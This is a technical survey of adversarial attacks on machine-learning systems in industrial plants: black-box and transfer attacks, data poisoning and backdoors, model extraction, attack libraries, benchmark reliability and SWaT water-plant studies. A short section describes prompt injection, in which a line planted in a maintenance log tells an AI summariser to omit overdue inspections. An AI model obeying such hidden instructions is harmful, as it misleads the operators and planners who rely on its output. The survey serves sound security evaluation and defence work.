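1. Find the boundary between right and wrong answers by binary search. Suppose the fault detector's first reading is 0 in a healthy record and 0.5 in the faulty one, with the other readings unchanged. A query at 0.25 returns healthy and one at 0.375 returns faulty, so the boundary lies between them. A few more queries narrow it down to 0.30.
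2. Estimate the gradient's direction there. The attacker tries many small random moves u, marks each +1 if the answer is wrong and −1 if it is right, and averages the products of mark and move. Moves that help reinforce one another, and the rest largely cancel out.
3. Step in that direction, then search back to the boundary.

*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that this approach does better than the Boundary Attack with the same number of queries. *ADBA* (2024) uses even fewer queries because it doesn't locate the boundary exactly. It compares two directions by testing both at the same distance and picks the one that fools the model.

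Chen and colleagues point out that a service may treat a burst of near-identical queries as fraud. The problem is worse for an intruder probing a plant's anomaly detector, because every query it classifies as anomalous raises an alarm. These methods seem much better suited to a copy of a commercial detector that the attacker has bought and can test in private.

A transfer attack needs few or no queries to the target, because the attacker computes the adversarial examples on a surrogate model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to train a surrogate without the target's training data. They began with a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit, and had the target label them. They trained a surrogate on these labels and used its gradient to create new inputs in the directions where its output changed fastest.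 They had the target label the new inputs too, and repeated the cycle. Finally, they computed adversarial examples on the surrogate with an ordinary gradient method.

Researchers tried this attack on models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, which misclassified 84%, 96% and 89% of the adversarial examples. The services were commercial, but the researchers had trained the models themselves on their own accounts. The results, now a decade old, show that the attack works when an attacker can query the model freely and knows roughly what its inputs look like.

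The input set doubles with every cycle, so it soon requires a large number of labels. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) limits the growth by adding a fixed number of new inputs per cycle after the first few cycles. Starting from 100 inputs, nine doublings would need 51,200 labels, while three doublings followed by six cycles of 400 new inputs need 3,200.

### Objects seen from many angles

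A perturbation computed for one photograph often fails when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by optimising over many views at once, a method they named expectation over transformation:

maximise the average, over random views v, of log P(t | v(x′)) − λ · d(v(x′), v(x))

Here x′ is the altered surface pattern, v(x′) is how it looks in one view, P is the probability the model gives to the wrong class t, and d measures the visible difference from the original. The constant λ sets the weight of that difference. At each step the attacker samples a new batch of angles, distances, lighting conditions and camera noise, and uses the average gradient to update the pattern.

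"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a 3D-printed turtle coloured so that an image classifier would label it a rifle. Of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle, gave another wrong answer for 16 and labelled 2 correctly. A printed baseball, coloured to be labelled an espresso, was labelled as one in 59 of 100 photographs. The objects and photographs were real, but the attackers had complete knowledge of the classifier, a public research model that was not connected to any equipment.

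A perturbation that has to work from a wider range of views must be larger, which makes it easier for people to notice. The same averaging can help an attacker who is unsure about sensor noise or calibration, and ConAML already does something similar for sensors the attacker cannot read.

### Corrupting what a model learns

**Label flipping**, the simplest poisoning attack, changes the labels on training records. For example, a plant might sort machines by vibration using six training records, with levels of 1, 2 and 3 labelled healthy and 7, 8 and 9 labelled faulty. The model puts its threshold halfway between the average healthy and faulty levels, at (2 + 8) / 2 = 5. If someone relabels the record at 7 as healthy, the averages become 3.25 and 8.5 and the threshold rises to about 5.9, so the model now classifies a machine that vibrates at 5.5 as healthy.

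**Optimised poisoning** replaces guesswork with a calculation. The attacker chooses the poisoned records P so as to

maximise L(target cases; θ*), where θ* = the parameters that minimise L(clean records + P; θ)

This problem is hard because it nests one optimisation inside another. For every change to P, the attacker has to work out what the model would learn from it. In the vibration example this is easy. One extra record labelled healthy, with a level of 20, raises the healthy average to 6.5 and the threshold to 7.25, so the known fault at 7 would pass as healthy. However, anyone who checked the records would find a level of 20 implausible for a healthy machine. If the attacker has to stay at 10 or below, the threshold rises only to 6. For larger models, the attacker estimates how the learned parameters shift as a poisoned record moves, and adjusts the record step by step. *ZOO* credits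 Biggio and colleagues with an effective early attack of this kind on support vector machines, a type of classifier that was common before deep networks.

To plant a **backdoor**, the attacker adds a trigger pattern to some training inputs and gives them the label the attacker wants. In effect, training then minimises

L(f(x), y) on clean records + L(f(x with trigger), t) on poisoned ones

A flexible model can fit both the normal and the poisoned training records, because the trigger hardly ever occurs in normal data. For the same reason, the model performs normally in tests on clean data. In a sensor series, the trigger might be a short, odd ripple in one temperature reading. The attacker needs access to the system twice, first to corrupt the training records and later to produce the ripple. Poisoning that only moves a threshold requires just the corrupted training records.

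### Copying a model

In model extraction, the attacker also queries the model, but the goal is the copy itself. A linear model that returns scores can be copied with very few queries, and the fault detector takes only four. With all three readings at 0, the score is −0.5, which is the offset. Setting one reading at a time to 1 gives scores of 1.5, −1.5 and 0.5, and subtracting the offset leaves the weights 2, −1 and 1.

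A neural network generally has no such shortcut, so the attacker trains a copy on the target's outputs, as Papernot and colleagues did with their surrogates. They aimed for a copy with similar boundaries between classes rather than the most accurate one. Such a copy is enough for evasion, but a competitor who wants to sell a diagnosis service needs one that diagnoses ordinary machines correctly.

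### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection works on language models and requires no gradients. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it processes as one stream of text, with no reliable separation between them, so an attacker can write instructions into the material. For example, a contractor could add a line to a maintenance log telling any AI system that summarises it to leave out the overdue inspections. If the model processes images, the attacker can also put the instructions in an image, where the text can be too faint for people to notice. The damage depends on what the model is connected to. An altered summary may mislead a planner, while a model with permission to issue work orders could be made to issue false ones.

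### Images, time series and sensor tables

Gradient methods that limit the largest change to any pixel suit images well, because an image has many pixels, all on the same scale, and each can be changed separately. A small change to every pixel usually leaves the picture looking the same. If the attacker alters a physical object instead of an image file, it makes sense to also average over different views of the object.

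In a **time series**, the same reading enters the model more than once. If a detector examines the last 60 seconds and moves forward one second at a time, each reading appears in 60 successive inputs. A perturbation that hides a fault in one input may expose it in the next. Projected gradient descent can handle this if it optimises one perturbation across all the overlapping inputs. An attacker working live must also choose each false value before knowing the readings that follow. Many experiments avoid this difficulty because they alter a finished recording, in which the later readings are already known.

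**Tabular sensor data** causes other problems. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that tables mix numbers with categories, that some columns cannot change, and that a numerically small change can still alter what a record means. Switching a valve status from open to closed changes only one column, but the record then describes a different operating state. Scale also matters, since a change of 0.1 is large in pH but trivial in litres per minute. Attackers usually leave the fixed columns unchanged, round or clip the others to valid values, and adjust linked columns to keep them consistent. JSMA seems useful when an attacker can reach only a few sensors, because it changes few features.

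Many tabular models are built from decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. Their gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and attacks that rely on it fail. Query attacks still work, as do transfer attacks from a neural surrogate and searches that try many candidates and keep the best. Dyrmishi and colleagues class these searches as meta-heuristic methods. The searches can seek a wrong output while applying soft penalties to candidates that break rules, but they require many model evaluations.

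The strength of an attack depends on the target. In a 2025 comparison by Nishad and colleagues, a standard attack was useless once it had to obey process rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues, also in 2025, call for adaptive attacks, which are designed around the particular defence in place. By that standard, running only the 2014 single-step method against a defended model tests very little. Projected gradient descent with several restarts is a more reasonable minimum for a model with usable gradients, but it should still follow the process rules.

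### Forecasts and actions

A model that forecasts a number has no class boundary to cross, so the attacker has to choose a direction in which to push the forecast or a tolerance that the error must exceed. To make a demand forecast too high, the attacker maximises f(x + δ). For a linear forecaster, the best step is again ε times the sign of each weight, which raises the forecast by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. An attack success rate can be interpreted only if the tolerance is stated. For example, an attack that always shifts the forecast by 2% has a success rate of 100% if the tolerance is 1%, and 0% if it is 5%.

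Some anomaly detectors predict their own inputs and base their alarm on the gap |x − x̂| between each reading x and its prediction x̂. Because the predictions are calculated from the readings, a false reading changes both x and x̂. The attacker therefore wants false values that the detector would predict from one another. Altering several readings together can hide a tampered reading more easily than altering one.

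With a model that chooses actions, such as a pump controller trained by trial and error, the attacker's objective runs over time:

maximise the total of cost(sₖ, aₖ) over steps k, where aₖ = π(sₖ + δₖ) and sₖ₊₁ = process(sₖ, aₖ)

The attacker gives the controller a false reading of the plant's state, and the controller responds with an action that changes the true state. Using a fast gradient step to push each action as far as possible from the correct one can achieve little. If false readings make a tank's pump run fast one second and slow the next, the tank level barely changes, but a small bias that always points the same way may eventually empty the tank. To find the best sequence of false readings, the attacker needs roughly accurate models of both the process and the controller, or long practice on a simulator that approximates both.

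## Which software tools carry out the attacks, and what can they test?

Free software libraries contain most of the well-known attacks, so nobody has to program them from scratch. The six-line code example on the *Foolbox* library's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, runs projected gradient descent on a batch of images at eight perturbation sizes.

An attack library like Foolbox is a collection of attacks that a tester can run on a model. A test platform loads models and data, runs attacks that often come from a library, and stores the results. A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing the scores of different models or attacks.

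### The attack libraries

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is the broadest of these tools. According to PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20*, it includes evasion, poisoning, model extraction and privacy attacks, and accepts images, tables, audio and video. It also works with XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which build decision-tree models that gradient attacks fail on. IBM started the project and donated it to the Linux Foundation. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, an IBM team still leads its development.

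The other libraries in the table focus on evasion attacks against neural networks, mostly with images. *CleverHans*, an undated catalogue entry on one of these libraries, lists images as the library's only input and Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot as its main maintainers. Goodfellow and Papernot developed several of the attacks described above.

| Library | Run by | Attacks | Data | Model frameworks | Latest release |
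|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | IBM team, Linux Foundation | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, privacy | Images, tables, audio, video | PyTorch, TensorFlow, scikit-learn, XGBoost and others | 1.20.1 (July 2025) |
| Foolbox | Bethge Lab | Evasion | Mainly images | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | 3.3.4 (mid-2024 or earlier) |
| CleverHans | Goodfellow and Papernot | Evasion | Images | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, JAX | 4.0.0 |
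| Torchattacks | H. Kim | Evasion | Mainly images | PyTorch | 3.5.1 (February 2024 or earlier) |
| Adversarial Library | Rony and Ben Ayed | Evasion | Mainly images | PyTorch 2.0 or later | Installs from the current code |

A tool's attacks can be less varied than their number suggests. For example, the Torchattacks documentation has more than 30 entries, but a dozen of them are the fast gradient sign method and its variants.

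Most of these projects have slowed down or stopped. ART still seems to get some maintenance, while Foolbox, CleverHans and Torchattacks look dormant. ART's latest version in June 2026 was still 1.20.1, released eleven months earlier, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. OpenTrain, an automated listing, dates the last change to ART's code to December 2025. Ecosyste.ms' *CleverHans* shows almost two years without changes to that library, and Ecosyste.ms' *Foolbox Native* shows more than a year without changes to Foolbox. Torchattacks was still at version 3.5.1 on PyPI in May 2026, the same version that Arch Linux's *python-torchattacks 3.5.1-1* (2023) listed by February 2024. The Adversarial Library aims to keep up with new versions of PyTorch, according to PyPI's *Adversarial Library*.

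People still use the older tools. Ecosyste.ms counted 13,827 downloads of Foolbox in a month, about half of ART's 27,716, though automated systems account for some of these. The mathematics of an attack doesn't go out of date, but the software around it changes. Foolbox's developers list PyTorch 1.10.1 as the version they test with, so someone with a model built in a recent version may have to fix Foolbox's code before using it.

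Industrial users can have the opposite problem. Plants keep equipment for a long time, so their models may be older than the tools. NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*, a copy of ART's release notes, records that ART 1.20.0 dropped support for two older frameworks, TensorFlow 1 and MXNet. An engineer testing a model built in TensorFlow 1 would need an earlier release of ART or the old code that, according to Ecosyste.ms, CleverHans keeps in a separate folder for this purpose.

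Test software can be a security risk. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists three critical vulnerabilities in ART up to version 1.20.1, each with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. All three are in a component that runs tests on Kubeflow, a system for managing machine learning jobs on groups of servers. One, which also appears in Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*, lets a malicious model file run code on the tester's computer when the component loads it. A plant that used this component to check a supplier's model for backdoors could therefore let in ordinary malware. The published descriptions don't suggest that the rest of ART has these flaws, but it makes sense to test outside models on a computer with no connection to the control network.

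### Test platforms and tools for language models

Armory, NIST's Dioptra and Microsoft's Counterfit are closer to test platforms than to attack libraries. They can make it much easier to repeat the same attack on several versions of a model and keep track of the settings. But if the attack itself is weak, the results will be wrong however well the test is organised.

SecML is a research library for the security of machine learning. Its offshoot SecML Malware alters Windows malware so that it evades detectors but still runs. Some attack tools therefore already handle inputs that must keep working after they are changed. Sensor readings have a similar constraint, because readings that contradict one another are useless to an attacker.

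PyRIT and garak test language models by sending them prompts and checking the replies, for instance to see whether a model follows instructions hidden in a document. They would suit an assistant that summarises maintenance logs, but neither is designed to compute a perturbation for a pressure reading.

### What a benchmark fixes

A benchmark makes test results comparable by fixing the data, the largest permitted perturbation and the set of attacks. Without these shared settings, two vendors could each report that their fault classifier resists 80% of attacks, even though one allowed perturbations of 0.01 and the other 0.05, or one used a single gradient step and the other a thousand.

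Researchers also have to decide how to count successful attacks. If a model is right about 90 of 100 records and an attack then fools it on 45 of those, the attack success rate is 50%. Some researchers also count the ten records that the model already got wrong, which makes the rate 55 of 100, or 55%. Either method is defensible, but a table that mixes them is misleading.

RobustBench, the best-known benchmark for image classifiers, measures accuracy under attack with AutoAttack, a fixed group of attacks. An image counts as correctly classified only if every attack in the group fails on it, so a developer can't get a good score by blocking only one method. However, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) object in *AttackBench* that RobustBench tests at a single, arbitrary perturbation size. A model that does well at that size might fail at a slightly larger one, and this wouldn't affect its score.

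TabularBench is closer to sensor data because it uses tabular data. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that it filters out adversarial examples that break the rules of the data, such as a record whose total no longer equals the sum of its parts. Without this filter, an attack could score well with records that an ordinary validity check would reject.

Using the same attacks in every test makes scores comparable, but if an attack is faulty, all the scores may be too high. DeepSec, an earlier platform from 2019, ran 16 attacks against 13 defended models and computed 12 measures. Researchers then criticised it heavily for flaws in its attack code.

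### AttackBench

Cinà, Rony and colleagues built AttackBench to test the attacks rather than the models. They ran 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks. The code came from six libraries (ART, Foolbox, CleverHans, Torchattacks, the Adversarial Library and DeepRobust) and from the attacks' original authors.

The targets were five classifiers of CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes, and four classifiers of ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection. Some had defences and some had none. For ImageNet the team left out implementations that had done poorly on CIFAR-10. (The number of runs is unclear. The paper gives a total of 815, but the parts it lists add up to 650.)

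Each attack could query the model up to 2,000 times per image, counting both requests for an output and requests for a gradient. This is fairer than limiting steps, since some attacks make more queries per step. A program wrapped around the model counted the queries. Once an attack reached the limit, the wrapper returned only correct classifications and zero gradients, so the attack could make no further progress. The wrapper also saved the smallest successful perturbation, because some libraries return the last one they tried even if an earlier one was better.

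The team scored each attack by its optimality, which is how close the attack comes to the smallest perturbations found by all the attacks together. A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

Suppose a fault detector classifies four records correctly. A strong attack can change those classifications with perturbations of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, while a weak version of the same attack needs perturbations twice as large (0.04, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16).

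| Largest perturbation allowed | Records still correct under the strong attack | Records still correct under the weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 75% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% |

Only the attack code differs between the two columns. A tester who uses the weak version with a limit of 0.03 will report that the detector is completely robust.

The optimality calculation covers perturbations from zero to 0.08, the size at which the best known attack fools the detector on every record. Any perturbation above 0.08 counts as 0.08, so an attack that never worked would score 0.08. The strong attack needs an average perturbation of 0.05, and the weak one needs 0.07. The weak attack's optimality is therefore (0.08 − 0.07) / (0.08 − 0.05), or about 33%, and the strong attack's is 100%.

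The differences in AttackBench were sometimes even larger. The table compares versions of APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. L1 measures the size of the changes to an image by adding them all up.

| Images and measure of size | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 | Original code, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | Original code or Adversarial Library, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
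| ImageNet, L2 | Adversarial Library, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | Adversarial Library, 97% | Original code, 39.1% |

The first row is the most quoted result, and Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) repeat it in *Evaluating the Evaluators* as a warning about ready-made attack code. The difference they found in the code was that ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original starts from one. Extra starts normally make an attack stronger. But APGD works with a fixed perturbation limit, so AttackBench ran it up to ten times on each image with different limits to find the smallest one that worked. Five starts at each limit can use up the 2,000 queries before the search reaches the small perturbations. The gap might therefore be much smaller for a tester with more queries.

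The two figures may not come from exactly the same attack, either. Cinà and colleagues list the attack behind the 90.9% as APGD-ℓ1, a variant designed for this measure of size, but list ART's version as plain APGD. The L∞ row avoids this problem, and the gap there is 20 points rather than 65, which is still enough to change a conclusion about a model.

The ImageNet rows show that the original implementation isn't always a safe choice. Its default error function differed from the Adversarial Library's, and this apparently reduced its optimality by more than half.

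A high success rate doesn't rule out such problems. With no limit on the perturbation, ART's version in the first row fooled the classifiers on 98.8% of images, but it needed much larger perturbations than necessary. A low success rate without a limit is a clear warning, because an attacker who may change anything could simply replace the picture. Foolbox's version of an attack called BB, for example, succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images under L1.

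Cinà and colleagues also found faults that made programs crash. The original code for BB crashes unless every image in the batch is already misclassified after the first step. DeepFool in Torchattacks and an attack called FMN in Foolbox could both crash by trying to read past the end of a list. The paper reports five programming errors but describes only these three. Crashes are less dangerous than faults that make an attack search badly, because a tester notices a crash but can miss a bad search, which still produces a number.

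Some attacks are weak even when implemented well. The fast gradient sign method had an optimality of about 63% under L∞ on CIFAR-10, with similar results in five libraries. Foolbox's version of the basic iterative method, which repeats the same step many times, reached 94.6%. No attack reached 100%, so it is better to run several and keep the best result for each input.

The AttackBench team isn't neutral about the winners. Rony and Ben Ayed wrote the Adversarial Library, which did very well, and members of the team also developed σ-zero and DDN, the top attacks for L0 and L2. This doesn't make the results wrong, as anyone can check whether a perturbation is smaller and still works. But the choice of default settings and 2,000 queries could favour some attacks, so a repeat by another group would be useful.

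It is also unclear how far the rankings apply to industrial models, because all nine targets were image classifiers. Only six of the 102 implementations were designed to change as few inputs as possible, which is the kind of attack an intruder with access to only a few sensors would need. The best of these six, σ-zero, came from its authors' own code rather than from one of the six libraries. The settings that caused problems, such as the number of starts and the error function, would still be in the code if someone used it on vibration data.

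### What an industrial tester has to add

Image libraries are usually designed for inputs that all run from 0 to 1 and share one perturbation limit. If a tester scales readings from a pH meter (0 to 14) and a flow meter (0 to 200 litres per minute) to that range, a limit of 0.05 allows a change of 0.7 in pH and 10 litres per minute in flow. It makes more sense to set a separate limit for each sensor, based on its noise or on how much an attacker could plausibly change its reading without being detected.

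The simplest way to account for the process rules is to run an ordinary attack and discard every result that breaks one, but this underestimates the attacker. With the two flow meters on one pipe, the tester would record a failed attack, although an attacker who changes both readings together still gets half the effect. The search for an attack therefore has to include the rules, as it does in ConAML, and an engineer has to find and check them for each plant.

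Time series need another addition, a small wrapper around the detector. If a detector examines 60 seconds at a time, a five-minute recording with one reading per second contains 241 overlapping windows. A library that treats each window as a separate image may give the same reading a different false value in each one, which no attacker could do. The wrapper avoids this by taking all 300 readings as a single input, running the detector on every window and returning the highest alarm score, which the attack then tries to keep low. To test a live attack, the tester would also have to hide later readings from the attack.

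Connecting the attack to a simulator or a controller is harder. An attack library sends an input to a model and gets an output back, but a simulated plant has to run for a while before the effect of a false reading appears. Most simulators also don't provide gradients, so testers have to use query attacks, and each query requires a complete run. If a run takes two minutes, an attack with 1,000 queries takes about 33 hours. A faster computer can shorten that in a simulation, but it can't make a physical tank connected to a real PLC fill any faster. Testers may therefore have to find promising attacks on a simple simulation first and try only a few of them on hardware.

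Query limits should depend on how many queries the attacker could make, rather than how many the tester's computer can run. A wrapper like AttackBench's could count the queries and stop the attack at the limit, which might be zero for a detector on a closed control network and almost unlimited for one that the attacker has bought. If the attacker has to query a detector that is in use, the wrapper could also end the attempt at the first alarm.

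The transfer rate can also overstate how often an attack developed on a surrogate succeeds against the target. Dyrmishi and colleagues define it as the share of examples that fool the target among those that already fooled the surrogate. If an attack fools the surrogate on 40 of 100 records and 20 of these also fool the target, the transfer rate is 50%. An operator needs the attacker's success rate over all the records, which is only 20%.

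AttackBench's results suggest that an industrial study should name its attack library, the version and any settings it changed. Depending on these, APGD could find nearly the smallest possible perturbation or miss it by a wide margin. Two simple checks would catch many of these problems. One is to run a second implementation of the same attack, and the other is to raise the perturbation limit until the attack succeeds every time. If it never does, the test is probably faulty, although process rules can also make some records impossible to attack.

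A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested, so a plant that retrains its detector every month would have to run the attacks again each time. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that retrain transport models automatically as new data arrive, and recommends monitoring robustness along with accuracy.

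## What has been tested in water treatment and process plants?

Most research on the cyber-security of water systems uses the SWaT and WADI plants or recordings from them, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems* (Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues, 2025). The model under attack is usually an anomaly detector, which the intruder wants to stop from raising an alarm.

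### The SWaT plant and its recordings

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that can treat five gallons (about 19 litres) of water a minute. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) describe its six stages in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*. The first stage stores raw water, and the second brings its quality up to standard. The water then passes through a fine membrane, an ultraviolet unit that removes leftover chlorine, and a reverse-osmosis stage, before the last stage distributes it. The plant has 25 sensors and 26 actuators (such as pumps and valves).

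The recordings cover eleven days of continuous running. The plant ran normally for seven days, and its researchers carried out 36 attacks over the other four. In one attack, they falsified the level reading of the first tank and switched off a pump to make the tank overflow. Others were meant to burst pipes or stop the filtration. The files have one row of readings per second. In the attack file, 53,900 of the 449,919 rows (about 12%) are labelled "attack", so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 88% of the rows.

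Those 36 attacks targeted the running plant, not a model. The studies of adversarial machine learning came later, and nearly all of them edit the files. Only two of the studies described below ran on a physical plant. Maiti and colleagues used the SWaT plant itself, and *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) used a small plant that mixes liquids.

### How the detector decides

Most of these detectors use one of two kinds of model to calculate the expected value of each reading. A forecasting model predicts it from the preceding readings. A reconstruction model, such as an autoencoder, compresses the current readings into fewer numbers and then rebuilds them. After training on normal operation, it tends to rebuild abnormal combinations of readings inaccurately.

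Suppose a detector monitors four readings, each scaled from 0 to 1, and raises an alarm when the mean squared error exceeds 0.02. Three readings match their predicted values. The fourth, a tank level, is 0.9 where the model predicts 0.5. The error is 0.4² / 4 = 0.04, and the alarm goes off. If an intruder reports the level as 0.7, the error is 0.2² / 4 = 0.01 and there is no alarm, although the water is still at 0.9. Any reported level between about 0.22 and 0.78 would pass.

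This assumes that the expected value stays at 0.5 when the reported level changes. That is reasonable for a forecasting model's next value, which depends only on earlier readings, but in a reconstruction model the expected value would change too. If it fell to 0.4, the error would be 0.3² / 4 = 0.0225 and the alarm would go off after all. If it rose to 0.6, the error would be only 0.0025.

Some detectors also add up errors over time. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain*, used one that ignores the normal part of each error and adds the rest to a running total. If normal errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, a steady gap of 0.2 adds 0.1 every second, and the total passes a threshold of 1.5 after 16 seconds. The false level of 0.7 would therefore hide the overflow for about a quarter of a minute. (The threshold of 1.5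 is one that Zizzo and colleagues used, and the other numbers are only for illustration.)

### Hiding attacks in recorded data

Erba and colleagues published early concealment attacks on reconstruction detectors in 2019 and 2020. According to Mustafa and colleagues, the attacks replaced the original readings with other values from each sensor's normal range. The changes could be large, because a value can be normal and still be far from the true one. An intruder in a waterworks needs false readings that look like normal operation but, unlike an attacker altering an image, has little reason to keep them close to the originals. ConAML also sets no limit on the size of the changes.

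Zizzo and colleagues used gradients instead. Their detector was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, which forecast readings of the flow into the tank and its water level in SWaT's first stage. Before the adversarial attack, it detected all three recorded attacks they examined on that stage. They then tried to hide the one that aimed to overflow the tank.

Their attacker had complete knowledge of the detector and of how the plant would behave, but could alter only the actuator readings sent to the detector, which report the states of the valve and pumps. The forecast uses these readings, so the attack moved the expected values towards the real ones, whereas the intruder in the example above moved the reported value towards the expected one. The attack kept the running totals for both sensors below their thresholds. When the attacker stopped, the actuator readings jumped back to their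 true values and the error rose sharply. An intruder would have to keep up the deception or accept that the alarm will go off late.

This was a single attack on recorded data, so it has no success rate. Zizzo and colleagues did not test any defences. They describe the attacker's capabilities as very strong, and they found that knowing how the process evolves was crucial to staying hidden, which suggests a less informed attacker would do considerably worse.

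Moradpoor and colleagues used a simulated plant. A computer model represents the chlorination of drinking water, with hot water standing in for chlorine, and software imitates the PLC. They ran ordinary attacks on the simulated plant, recorded the results and selected 120,000 records, half of them from attacks. They trained supervised detectors on labelled examples of both normal operation and attacks. They planned to use the pumps' energy consumption, but removing redundant columns left only one of the four voltage and current readings, so the detectors relied mostly on temperature, level and flow.

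They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random attack record a more suspicious score than a random normal one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | No evasion | Fast gradient sign | Saliency map (JSMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The attacker could alter the test records and use the model's gradients. The gradient steps were between 5% and 30% of each reading's range. An operator would easily notice a 30% step in a tank level on screen, so the results for steps that large are weak evidence that the attack could go undetected. Moradpoor and colleagues did not test a defence. The plant was simulated, but they altered the records after the simulation had finished, so this counts as a test on recorded data.

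Mustafa and colleagues (2025) used adversarial examples mainly to train detectors. They applied JSMA to the SWaT attack file, with full knowledge of the target neural network, and produced 112,480 altered rows. They added these to the 410,400 rows of normal operation and trained three classifiers based on decision trees on the mixture. Then they tested the classifiers on the original attack file.

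The headline accuracy is 95%, but 88% of the rows are normal, so the random forest reached 88% by classifying every row as normal. The best classifier, which used gradient boosting, detected 34,060 of the 53,900 attack rows (63%) with no false alarms. A single decision tree detected 59% in its best run and less than 0.1% in its worst.

Mustafa and colleagues stress that they never trained directly on the attack data, but they made the altered rows from the same file they used for the test, so the attacks were hardly new to the classifiers. They report no comparison with classifiers trained on the unperturbed attack rows, which would have shown whether the perturbations helped. They also claim that adversarial examples significantly reduce the detection rate of existing detectors, but give no before-and-after figures. They say they used the operational SWaT testbed, but the experiments used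 only its files. The study therefore provides only weak evidence about the defence, limited to recorded data, and even weaker evidence about evasion.

### Tests on moving water

Maiti and colleagues (2022) attacked detectors that learn rules from plant data, such as which readings always change together. Moradpoor and colleagues report that Maiti's team altered sensors and actuators in one or more stages of the physical SWaT plant and increased false alarms by up to 80%, though it is unclear whether this means 80% more alarms or a false alarm rate of 80%. As a defence, Maiti's team developed nine rule checkers based on the plant's design instead of its data. These raised no false alarms under attack, but they also didn't detect the attacks.

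The plant in *Baiting AI* has two reservoirs that feed a mixing tank. A real Siemens PLC controls the valves and a pump over an industrial network. *Baiting AI* presents its attack as a threat to water treatment, but the rig looks more like a batch process in a chemical or pharmaceutical plant, where recipes require exact amounts of each liquid.

The attacker delays genuine messages between the PLC and the equipment, without falsifying any readings. If a valve lets through half a litre a second and the command to close it arrives 0.2 seconds late, the tank gets a tenth of a litre too much. Repeated delays can spoil the mixture and make valves work more often, which wears them out. Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to suit blending, dosing and filtration best, because these processes vary a little anyway. On fast-moving machinery, even a delay of a few milliseconds might be noticeable.

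Two programs learned by trial and error when to interfere and which messages to delay. The reward for each action was

αD + β(1 − C)

where D is the disturbance to the process and C is how easily a detector could notice the action. The main experiments used α = 0.55 and β = 0.45, so disturbance counted for slightly more than stealth. Dividing the job between two programs helped. They needed about 450 practice runs to learn a stable strategy, while a single program that did both jobs needed about 1,200 and was easier to detect.

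Pasikhani and colleagues trained the attacker in a simulation and then ran it on the physical plant. Five neural networks monitored the network traffic. The table gives the share of attack samples that each one detected (its recall). The first column of figures covers crude attacks that delayed messages at random, and the other columns cover the learned attack in its cautious "low and slow" form.

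| Detector | Random delays | Learned attack, no knowledge of detector | Learned attack, partial knowledge | Learned attack, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 84.4% | 69.8% | 28.2% | 0.06% |
| CNN | 95.6% | 69.2% | 31.3% | 0.05% |
| ResNet | 99.4% | 69.8% | 31.4% | 0.10% |
| LSTM | 91.1% | 69.6% | 36.9% | 0.10% |
| Transformer | 96.6% | 69.4% | 31.7% | 0.09% |

In the black-box test, the detectors still caught about 70% of the attack, but only about 51% of their alarms were correct, compared with 82% to nearly 100% for the random delays. If the test had 100 attack samples and 100 normal ones, a detector with these scores would flag about 70 of the attack samples and 68 of the normal ones, which is barely better than chance. So the attack may have made the detectors almost useless even though it required no knowledge of them, but this depends on how many of the samples were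 normal.

The random delays are also a poor baseline. They were cruder than the learned delays, so detection may have fallen partly because the learned delays left less to detect. The cautious attack shifted the process from its target values by about 3% over 100 runs. A more aggressive version shifted it by 9%, but most of the detectors still caught about 60% of that attack when the attacker had partial knowledge. A 3% shift could go unnoticed in some products, such as a cleaning fluid, but ruin a batch of medicine.

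The attacker needs demanding access in every column: control of the PLC, the input and output equipment, or the link between them. Delays have an advantage over false commands because the contents of each message remain genuine. Even the black-box attacker had a simulation close enough to the real plant to learn from, and had practised there on detectors that the researchers had built. The final tests used new detectors with different features, which makes the result more convincing than if they had reused the same ones.

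Pasikhani and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which the defender trains the detectors on the attacker's examples. Recall against the cautious attack rose to 43–50% when the attacker had partial knowledge, but only to 5–7% when it had full knowledge. Against the black-box attacker, recall hardly changed, but the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 51% to 60%. The best combination of defences included several detectors voting together and one that had learned by trial and error. Its average recall was 52%, compared with 33% for the voting detectors alone.

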